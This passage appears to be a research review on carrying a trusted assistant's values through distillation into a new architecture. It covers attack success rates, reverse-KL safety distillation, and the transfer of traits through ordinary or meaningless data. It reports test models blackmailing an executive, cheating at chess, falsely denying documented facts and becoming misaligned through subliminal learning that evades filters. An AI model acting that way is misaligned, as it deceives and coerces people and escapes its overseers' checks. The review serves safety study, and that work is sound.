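Repairing Llama-2 took 250 harmful prompts, 1,250 task examples and about 15 minutes of training. But when the researchers replaced the chat format with a minimal one, the repaired model complied with 19.7% of harmful prompts. Guo and colleagues regard this as a limit on how robust any such repair can be. The original model complied with 18.6% in that format, though, so the student seems to have copied its teacher closely, including this weakness. A developer who distils a trusted model should expect the student to inherit its vulnerabilities.

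The published algorithm trains the student with a forward KL loss on examples from a dataset. It has no step in which the student writes text, so despite the title, it is not on-policy in the usual sense. The results support using a separate teacher for each kind of prompt, but they provide little evidence about the benefit of training on the student's own replies. During a change of architecture, a developer could similarly let the old assistant supervise prompts that involve values and a more capable model supervise the rest. This is an extrapolation from the results and would need to be tested.

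*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on its own replies. The teacher is a steered copy of the student. To steer it, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, find a direction associated with refusing, and add that direction to the activity at every token. The steered copy refuses almost everything, including harmless requests, so copying it completely would ruin the student.

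To copy only part of the steering's effect, the researchers find the 50 tokens whose probability it raises most consistently, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The student then writes eight replies to each of 100 harmful prompts, and the reverse KL applies only to those 50 tokens.

| Model | Attack success rate before and after | General ability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87%, 0.91% | 71.68, 71.39 |
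| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59%, 1.48% | 68.90, 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26%, 4.06% | 63.61, 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75%, 3.54% | 63.64, 63.18 |

The attack success rates are averages over seven benchmarks, and the ability scores are averages over five. Reverse KL preserved ability better than forward KL. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.76 on mathematics and coding with reverse KL and 49.45 with forward KL. Both Llama students still complied with far more harmful requests than their steered teachers, which complied with almost none. None of the twelve benchmarks specifically measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the most likely side effect of using such a teacher. SafeSteer also makes a model refuse more than it did before, whereas a developer preserving values wants the student to refuse as often as the old model.

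### Text the teacher would never write

On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities in contexts that the teacher would rarely reach by itself, and those probabilities may not reflect the values the developer trusts. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, gives low probability to the tokens that lead the student into this error, but high probability to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the student's reasoning.

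The same problem can occur with a harmful reply. Suppose the student opens with "Sure, here is how", which the teacher would almost never write. The opening receives a large penalty, but once those words are in the context, the teacher may predict the instructions that follow about as confidently as the student does, so the loss does not correct them. If the opening token has a penalty of 6 and the next 199 have none, the average over the reply is only 0.03. The update can still make "Sure" less likely, but it does not teach the student to stop after a bad opening.

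Some teachers are especially prone to this. Li and colleagues attribute one failure in their experiments to Llama-3-8B's safety training being concentrated in the first few tokens of its replies. When they selected the 50 tokens from the unsteered model's replies, most were line breaks and other formatting. The student learned to insert blank paragraphs, and the success rate of attacks against it on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%. A steered teacher avoids the problem because the steering acts at every token, so the teacher keeps assigning higher probability to refusal deep into a reply.

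Training this way can also reward repetition. Gu and colleagues found that students sometimes wrote repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. A teacher can give high probability to the tenth copy of a sentence after reading nine. A low reverse KL therefore doesn't rule out repetition, although Thinking Machines Lab calls the measure "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher gives the text a high probability. The risk may be greater for converted students, which are already prone to repetition. To make degenerate text rarer, Gu's team sampled each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. The short early replies that Raje's team used may have helped for a similar reason.

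*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers another remedy. The student writes a complete reply, which the method divides into steps. From the start of each step, the teacher writes its own version of that step, and the student trains on it. The starting points still come from the student, but the teacher can show several tokens of recovery in a row. If the student has begun to explain how to break into a house, the teacher's version of the next step might be a refusal. This works only if the teacher tends to stop partway through a harmful reply, so a developer should test the teacher on harmful openings before training.

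### When the models split text differently

All these losses compare probabilities token by token, which is simple only if both models use the same vocabulary. *OPRD (2026)*, for example, assumes they do. A converted student normally shares the teacher's vocabulary, but a student built on another base model may not. One model's tokenizer may keep "unethical" as a single token, while the other's splits it into "un" and "ethical".

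Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) avoids matching tokens at all. It sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest, fills the shorter list with zeros and adds up the differences:

$$\sum_i \left|p_{(i)}-q_{(i)}\right|,$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the teacher's $i$-th largest probability and $q_{(i)}$ is the student's. This teaches the student how certain to be, but not what to be certain about. If the teacher gives "Sorry", "Why" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the student gives them 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, the sorted lists are identical. The loss is zero although the student has reversed the teacher's preference between refusing and complying.

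GOLD, a method from Hugging Face, keeps more of the meaning than ULD. It first groups neighbouring tokens so that each student group spells the same text as a teacher group, then multiplies the probabilities within each group. If the student gives "un" a probability of 0.5 and then "ethical" 0.8, its probability for "unethical" is 0.4, which the loss can compare with the teacher's probability for the single token. GOLD then compares tokens that appear in both vocabularies directly and uses ULD's sorting only for the rest. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are in both vocabularies, the forward KL for the reversed student is 1.17 instead of the zero that sorting gives. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* cites the GOLD work as evidence that on-policy distillation outperforms off-policy distillation.

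Even with GOLD, the comparison is approximate where the vocabularies differ, which is a good reason for a developer to keep the old tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) if possible. If the new architecture needs a different one, the student can first learn from the teacher's written replies, which any tokenizer can split. GOLD can then provide token-by-token scores for the student's own text.

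## Which dispositions transfer through ordinary responses

Several experiments from 2026 found that students trained on a teacher's ordinary replies picked up some of its dispositions, even though most of what an assistant writes, such as a solution to an equation or a draft of a letter, does not obviously express its values. Most of the researchers tracked undesirable traits and wanted to prevent their transfer. A developer who trusts the teacher wants its dispositions to transfer, and can use the same experiments to learn which ones are likely to.

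### Three traits that crossed architectures

In July 2026, an independent researcher collected teacher models' replies to 20,000 general prompts like those used to fine-tune Olmo 3, a model with public training data. The researcher used LoRA to train student models from other model families on the replies, then tested each student for a trait that its teacher showed strongly.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Change of architecture |
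|---|---|---|---|
| Distress when told it is wrong | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Transformer to hybrid |
| Blackmail in a test scenario | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | Transformer to hybrid |
| False denials about China | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Hybrid to transformer |

The researcher chose these pairs to change the model family, but they also change the architecture. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a decoder-only transformer. Gemma 3 is also a transformer, although *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) notes that some of its attention layers cover only nearby text. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes the Mamba hybrid with eight attention layers. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base lists eight attention layers and 24 layers of Gated DeltaNet, the kind of linear attention that Raje and colleagues used. None of the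 students was converted from its teacher, so copied weights cannot explain the results.

To test for distress, the researcher repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and another model rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 to 10. The Qwen student showed more distress than a control student trained on replies from Llama 3.1 70B. Its distress was much milder than its teacher's, with most of its negative passages rated 1 or 2, but it produced lines such as "I am losing my mind".

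Filtering did not remove the trait. The researcher deleted all 1,011 examples in which a judge model found any negative emotion, and the student still averaged 0.68. Combining several rounds of judging almost doubled the number of deletions, to 1,988, but lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and finds messages about an executive's affair. In the version used here, it also has a goal that conflicts with the company's plans. Gemma 4, the teacher, blackmailed the executive almost every time. Nemotron did so in 4.7% of runs before training on Gemma's replies and 25.8% afterwards. Qwen3.5-9B-Base almost never did so after training on Gemma's replies (0 to 1%).

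The difference may have arisen because Nemotron had already been post-trained and could handle tools and long reasoning better. The researcher found little support for this explanation, because both students used tools inconsistently and engaged with the scenario. In one run, the Qwen student dismissed the affair as a personal matter, while the Nemotron student often considered using it as leverage even when it decided not to. Nemotron also blackmailed occasionally before it was trained on Gemma's replies, so those replies may have strengthened an existing tendency.

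The third test used 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, about which the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, often repeats the Chinese government's position. The teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts. Llama denied about 1% before training and about 35% after, even though the researcher had removed the only four of the 20,000 replies that a classifier linked to sensitive Chinese subjects. Llama had moved about four fifths of the way to the teacher's rate, compared with about a fifth for blackmail.

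*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* reports the opposite result for another pair of models, in an experiment meant to resemble commercial tasks. The prompts might explain the disagreement, because early follow-up work on the Llama result suggests that replies about politics in general may carry the trait, and commercial tasks might produce few of those.

### The teacher's influence and the prompts' influence

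A month earlier, Google DeepMind had published an experiment that kept the student and prompts the same and changed only the answers. The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of the Olmo prompts, each time with answers from a different source: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, or the two reasoning models that had written Olmo's original training data. Most of these sources belonged to other model families, but the experiment was not designed to test a change of architecture.

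Two traits depended on the teacher: blackmail, tested in a modified version of the same scenario, and date confusion, in which a model asked to summarise a document from 2026 doubts that the year is 2026. Both appeared when the student trained on Gemini's answers and were largely absent when it trained on Olmo's. Across the three single teachers, the student scored higher on each trait when its teacher did. But the students were less confused about dates than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so the amount of transfer varied by trait.

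Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own fine-tuning data to the Olmo prompts. Changing the source of the answers to those prompts then made little difference. After training on the same data, the Gemini base model also showed more distress than the Olmo base model, so part of the trait may come from pretraining.

The students' different starting points may explain why this result seems to conflict with the transfer of distress from Gemma to Qwen. If Gemini's base model already tends towards distress, and none of the answers show it how to react to repeated criticism, it may keep that tendency whichever teacher it learns from. Gemma 3 27B is also an unusually distressed teacher, so its replies may carry a stronger signal.

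### Why deleting examples fails and replacing them works

Google DeepMind's researchers then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. From the 10,000 prompts, they picked out 734 for which an answer mentioned a date, to test date confusion, and 540 for which a model role-played, to test blackmail. Each trait appeared when its selected prompts had Gemini's answers and all the others had Olmo's, but not when the two sources were swapped.

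Deleting the role-play prompts had almost no effect, and a student trained on Gemini's answers to all the other prompts still blackmailed. The same pattern appeared across architectures in the July experiments. Deleting 844 role-play prompts left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26.2%, while replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from the Qwen3.5-9B assistant reduced it to 8.7%.

Google DeepMind discusses several explanations for the failure of filtering. They can overlap, and the evidence does not settle which is right.

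The data left after filtering may contain mild examples of the trait that a judge misses or treats as harmless. A slightly exasperated apology can get past a filter for distress, and thousands of such replies could together transfer the trait.

The student may infer what kind of assistant would have written all these answers, and then behave as that assistant would in new situations. This explanation applies the persona selection model to fine-tuning. If the remaining answers still sound as if they came from an assistant that enjoys dramatic role-play, the student may act like that assistant in the blackmail scenario.

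The fine-tuning data may underspecify how the student should act in the test situation, leaving the student to rely on habits from pretraining. Deleting more fine-tuning examples cannot correct those habits.

A calculation shows how the persona explanation could account for the difference between deleting and replacing. Suppose the student begins with even odds on whether the author of its training answers has a certain trait. Each of 10,000 ordinary answers is 1.0005 times as likely to come from an author with the trait as from one without it. Together they give odds of

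$$1.0005^{10{,}000} \approx 148$$

to 1 that the author has the trait. Deleting 500 answers lowers the odds only to about 115 to 1. But suppose the developer replaces those 500 with answers that are each 1.02 times as likely to come from an author *without* the trait. The odds become

$$\frac{1.0005^{9{,}500}}{1.02^{500}} \approx \frac{1}{173}.$$

Deletion removes a little evidence for the trait, while replacement adds much stronger evidence against it. These numbers are invented, and a network does not literally store such odds. The same reasoning would work if the student were simply generalising from mild examples.

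Some evidence favours the persona explanation. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share from Gemini, which they regard as mild support. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Olmo 3 32B identified itself as a GPT model 70.5% of the time after fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o, compared with 45.5% after fine-tuning on human answers. The student apparently picked up information about the source of the answers.

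Still, a student can pick up a teacher's dispositions without believing it is the teacher. In the July experiments, the researcher removed every reply that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as distressed. Google DeepMind also argues against the idea that the student infers a single "Gemini" character, because the three traits it studied behaved so differently.

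Subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through meaningless data, is a less likely explanation here because the teachers and students had different base models.

### A preference learned from correct science answers

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference a student has picked up. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, avoided this problem by making versions of one teacher that differed mainly in a single disposition. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios in which an operational goal conflicts with people's welfare. In one, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed.

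The researchers measured the result with ManagerBench, a test in which a model managing an operation chooses between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original teacher avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. All three scored about the same on knowledge tests and refused harmful requests at similar rates.

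All the teachers then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often students avoided harm on ManagerBench after training on these answers.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
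|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Every student's scores ranked in the same order as its teachers' scores, although all the training answers were correct solutions to the same questions. The harm-avoiding students also became more reluctant to sacrifice property, so they had become more cautious in general as well as more concerned about people. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher. Granite then scored between 30% and 31% whichever version of the teacher trained it. The experiment changed the base model and usually the model family, but it did not test a change in architecture.

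To find what carried the preference, the researchers compared the two modified teachers' predictions at every position in the answers. The teachers disagreed about the most likely next token at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "the". Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce the gap. A developer would be unlikely to spot such a signal by reading the answers.

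Even after Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the answers, students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one. The choice of paraphrasing model also mattered. When Ministral paraphrased the original teacher's answers, Qwen2.5 ended up 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than before training. A developer who has another model paraphrase a trusted teacher's replies may therefore also pass on some of the paraphrasing model's dispositions.

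The preference also transferred through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher wrote no answers. The gap between students of the two modified teachers was about seven points for Qwen2.5 and nine for Granite. These gaps are smaller than with written answers, but the comparison is not fair because the training settings differed and the researchers had not tuned them. The result suggests that the on-policy stage of a conversion could pass on dispositions even when its prompts are about ordinary knowledge.

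### Using replacement to correct a teacher's flaws

A trusted assistant may still have faults that its developer doesn't want to pass on. The evidence so far suggests having a better model answer the prompts most closely related to each fault, and keeping the old assistant's answers to the rest.

The July experiments tested this on the false denials about China. The researcher added 660 prompts about China to the general set, which made up about 3% of the data. When Qwen answered the added prompts too, the Llama student denied 48% of documented facts, about as many as its teacher. When Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest about China, answered them instead, the student denied around 5%.

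Tang and Yen varied the share of the harm-accepting teacher's answers that they replaced with the original teacher's, across their whole set of science questions. With none replaced, Qwen2.5 avoided harm 31.0% of the time. Replacing a quarter raised this to 39.3%, and replacing half raised it to 47.4%, about the level of a student that learned only from the original teacher. Granite needed three quarters of the answers replaced. These questions had no obvious connection with harm, which may be why so many answers had to change.

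Repairing the student afterwards was less successful. Tang and Yen gave students of the original and harm-accepting teachers the same preference training, in which a model learns to favour the safer of two answers. Harm avoidance rose to 52.1% in the original teacher's Qwen2.5 student and 39.3% in the harm-accepting teacher's, so most of the difference between them remained. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 replies from a safety dataset reduced harm avoidance to about 3% in both students.

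Replacing responses to remove a fault requires the developer to know about the fault and find the relevant prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers had to guess that role-play was connected with blackmail. Many other changes also affected how often the student blackmailed. It did so more often when the researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which at least one of the models had refused.

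### Refusals are easier to lose

Developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests more often than they test any other disposition, and ordinary replies are a poor way to pass this disposition on. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference in refusals between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. But the teachers themselves refused at similar rates, so there was little difference to transfer.

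It is better to compare each student before and after training on the original teacher's answers. That teacher complied with 29.1% of the potentially harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Ministral's compliance fell from 68.0% to 57.7% and Granite's from 32.7% to 24.6%. But Qwen2.5's rose from 34.1% to 48.9%, so training on science answers from a teacher that refuses more often than the student can make the student refuse less.

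Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found a similar loss within model families. They distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen assistants into smaller ones of the same family, using 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. The smaller assistants could already refuse harmful requests before this training.

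The researchers tried two formats, a chat format with the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, and a plain format without them. The table shows attack success rates in the chat format on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Student and test | Before | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
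| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Llama's HarmBench rate more than tripled even though its teacher was a safety-trained assistant and the data were harmless. None of the prompts called for a refusal, so the student was trained only to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's answers in the chat format did about as much damage as distillation to Qwen on both tests and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench. In those cases, the main cause seems to be training on harmless instructions, whether or not the answers come from a teacher.

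Training in the chat format also changed the models internally. Budathoki and colleagues measured the direction in each student's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and compared it with the original direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. The similarity was at least 0.97 in all three families after plain-format training, but only 0.75 for Llama and just over 0.5 for Gemma and Qwen after chat-format training.

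Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in the plain format and deploying the student in the chat format, but caution that this needs more testing. Some of the apparent benefit depends on testing in a format the student didn't train on. In plain-format tests, Gemma's HarmBench rate rose from 17.8% to 34.8% after plain-format training, but only to 27.6% after chat-format training. Plain-format students also improved less at following instructions.

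They also gave the teacher and student different formats, and concluded that the student's format was the main cause of the damage. Their Llama results do not fit that conclusion well, because the damage was larger when the two formats matched. Llama's HarmBench rate was 39.8% when both models used the chat format and 29.8% when both used the plain one, but 13.4% when only the student used the chat format and 11.4% when only the teacher did.

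Adding harmful prompts helps, but it does not make a student as safe as its teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six smaller assistants. Each teacher received a prompt with the relevant safety policy, then generated reasoning and a reply. The students trained on the reasoning and reply without the policy. Larger and safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. All the models were transformers, and only some of the teacher-student pairs crossed model families.

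When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, the students often gave mostly safe replies to prompts that had produced an unsafe reply when sampled only once. The students had acquired the disposition to refuse, but acted on it inconsistently. A student's probabilities and internal activity most resembled those of its original model when its replies were unsafe. Choosing whichever of the eight replies least resembled the original model cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks.

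Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that a student's unsafe replies come from its original model. Their evidence is a correlation, which would also appear if distillation had mainly changed how the students refuse and left every other kind of reply closer to the original. If they are right, a converted student has an advantage because its original model is the teacher. The old behaviors that reappear should then mostly be the teacher's, provided the new layers still work well enough to produce them.

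### What makes transfer likely

Ordinary replies mostly transferred tendencies that appear in situations with no fixed correct response, such as reacting to criticism with distress, using someone's secret as leverage, and accepting a small risk of injury to meet a goal. These tendencies may affect many replies slightly, which would explain why filters miss them. A tendency to refuse barely affects answers to harmless questions, and training on those answers can weaken it.

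Transfer was clearest when the teacher showed the trait strongly and the prompts included related material, such as role-play for blackmail. It also depended on the student's starting point. Nemotron picked up blackmail but the Qwen base model did not, and Gemini's base model showed much the same distress whichever teacher it learned from. Transfers across architectures were partial even when they succeeded, and those experiments covered three undesirable traits in students with their own pretraining. Nobody appears to have repeated them on a converted student or with a desirable trait such as care around children.

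A developer should therefore train the new model on the trusted teacher's replies to a broad range of prompts, without having another model rewrite those replies. To transfer refusals, the prompts also need to include harmful requests and similar harmless ones.

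## Whether hidden traits need a shared base model

When a student model learns a teacher's habits from ordinary answers, the wording usually contains some hint of them. In subliminal learning, the student can pick up traits from data with no such hint, even lists of numbers. The first experiments suggested that this happens only when teacher and student come from the same base model. If so, a student built on another base could not acquire traits this way, and a converted one might not either. Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on how strict this condition is.

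### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted or fine-tuned a teacher model to have a trait, such as a love of owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, although it had been fine-tuned only on numbers.

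*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a GPT-4.1 student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoned through mathematics problems. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Its student became misaligned too, even though Cloud and colleagues trained it only on reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. They could not find the traits by reading the data, and language models asked to look for them did not find them reliably.

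Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Among different GPT models, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the numbers contain model-specific patterns that don't affect a model with a different origin.

### Why a shared start helps

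They also proved a theorem about this, and its core is short. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$. Teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\delta$ to those weights. Its outputs on $x$ then change by approximately $J(x)\,\delta$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight at $\theta_0$.

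The student now takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$, its weights change by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,\delta.$$

The dot product of the two changes shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step cannot move the student's weights against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the input. The square is zero only if the change did not affect the teacher's outputs on that input. The argument also works for KL divergence, which behaves like a squared distance when two distributions are close.

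Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one gradient step on a loss $L$, which might measure how rarely it names owls. Then $\delta$ points in the direction in which $L$ falls fastest, and a student step that has a positive dot product with $\delta$ also lowers $L$. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers therefore makes it name owls more often.

A model with two weights illustrates why a shared base model can matter. Its output on number prompts is $w_1 + w_2$, and its liking for owls is $w_2$. Training raises the teacher's $w_2$ by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is trained only on the number output. Gradient descent raises its $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 0.05 each, so the student picks up half of the teacher's increase in liking for owls. A student with a different base model might have a number output of $w_1 - w_2$,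 with its liking for owls still equal to $w_2$. To raise that output by 0.1, gradient descent raises $w_1$ by 0.05 and *lowers* $w_2$ by 0.05, so this student learns the same change in number output but likes owls less.

The example also shows a limit of the theorem. Its guarantee covers the overall direction in weight space and the loss that the teacher trained on, but not every answer to every question. The first student's $w_1$ rose although the teacher's did not, so any behaviour that depends only on $w_1$ moved away from the teacher's.

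*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also bases its one-step derivation on the fact that two models with the same weights have the same Jacobian. If the Jacobians differ, the square becomes a product of two different quantities and can have either sign. If the architectures differ, the student has no set of weights that corresponds exactly to $\delta$.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement that does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change, and real distillation takes thousands of steps. At first, a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal, but it can also reduce the fraction of the change that the student recovers. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

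Cloud and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small image classifier. The student learned to classify handwritten digits by training only to match the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. It trained on no images of digits and on none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes. Hinton and colleagues had removed only one digit from the distillation data.

### Steering vectors and LoRA

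The theorem does not explain what changes inside a large language model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activity, like the one SafeSteer used. They measured the average difference in Qwen2.5-7B's activity between the prompt "You love cats" and a neutral prompt. After training on numbers generated by the cat-loving teacher, the student's activity had shifted in nearly the same direction.

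They then removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the transfer. When they added the direction to a teacher with no cat prompt, its numbers transferred the preference. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of its new preference for cats. The theory also predicted which traits would transfer. Steering could not make Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer those animals from numbers either.

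On this account, adding the "cat" direction has an effect that any model could detect, such as more talk of cats, and side effects on unrelated text that are specific to one model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the side effects. To test this, Blank and colleagues steered Qwen and OLMo, each with its own vector for a trait, and checked whether this helped them predict text from a teacher with that trait. Steering reliably helped when the text came from the same model. But steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, which fits the view that hidden traits do not pass between the two. Steering did help two OLMo models with a common origin predict each other's text.

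Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA trains an addition to each weight matrix, and a setting called the rank limits how many independent directions that addition can use. Before training, a Qwen2.5-7B model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For other animals, the rate peaked at other ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

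The students' preference also depended on the system prompt they had trained with. The student that scored 50.4% had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and its score fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues tested it without that prompt. Applying the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the preference. A developer would have little use for a disposition that disappears when the operator changes the system prompt.

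Both groups found that full fine-tuning did not work, and Blank and colleagues also found that the student needed an adaptive optimizer, a training algorithm such as Adam that scales each weight's updates separately. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later reported exceptions to both findings. In Pythia-160M, a small transformer, plain gradient descent transferred preferences once the learning rate was several hundred times higher than Adam's. Gradient descent also worked with full fine-tuning, though the transfer was weaker. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, a common version of Adam, still gave no transfer at any of eight learning rates.

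### Skills and conditional rules

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a value. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits. The teacher and student came from the same model in each of these experiments.

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% correct | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
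| Replying in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Numbers | 95.5% in French | 23.5% | 0.0% with a man's name |
| Cheating in a chess environment | Numbers | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is the closest of these to a disposition, because the student had to learn both a behaviour and when to use it. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, which has mostly linear-attention layers, so subliminal learning also works in a hybrid model. For the cheating result and the main French result, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. With sampled numbers alone, the student needed a dataset 50 times as large to learn the French rule.

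These results also show a limit of the steering-vector account. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A single optimized vector performed as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. On inputs that fell between those used in training, the vector explained 11% of the variation in the correct outputs, while the student explained 29%. A student can therefore learn something more general than one fixed shift at one layer.

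Dubiński and colleagues tested one pair of different models, training Nemotron 3 Nano, one of NVIDIA's Mamba hybrids, on answers from the letter-counting Qwen teacher. The student counted letters correctly in 9.5% of phrases, against 9.3% for a control student. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. The experiment changed both the model family and the architecture, so it cannot show which of them blocked the transfer.

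### Transfer between different base models

The strongest evidence that a shared base model is not strictly required comes from Tang and colleagues, who varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both, and versions of OLMo-1B trained on different collections of text. None of the models had been post-trained.

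Each teacher learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, then wrote number sequences. Students trained on 10,000 of these sequences, while control students trained on sequences from the unmodified teacher. The researchers repeated this with many training settings and counted the runs in which a student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than every comparable control did.

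| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
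| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every condition had far more successes than chance would produce. There were 774 between Pythia and OLMo, whereas 95% of random reshufflings of the results produced 229 or fewer. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights. But the gains in the table exclude failed runs, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller than the table shows. Sharing starting weights clearly increased transfer in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no detectable difference unless the two models were identical.

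The paper counts Pythia and OLMo as different architectures, but both are transformers, so the result is not direct evidence about state-space students. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, although this hardly happened with OLMo.

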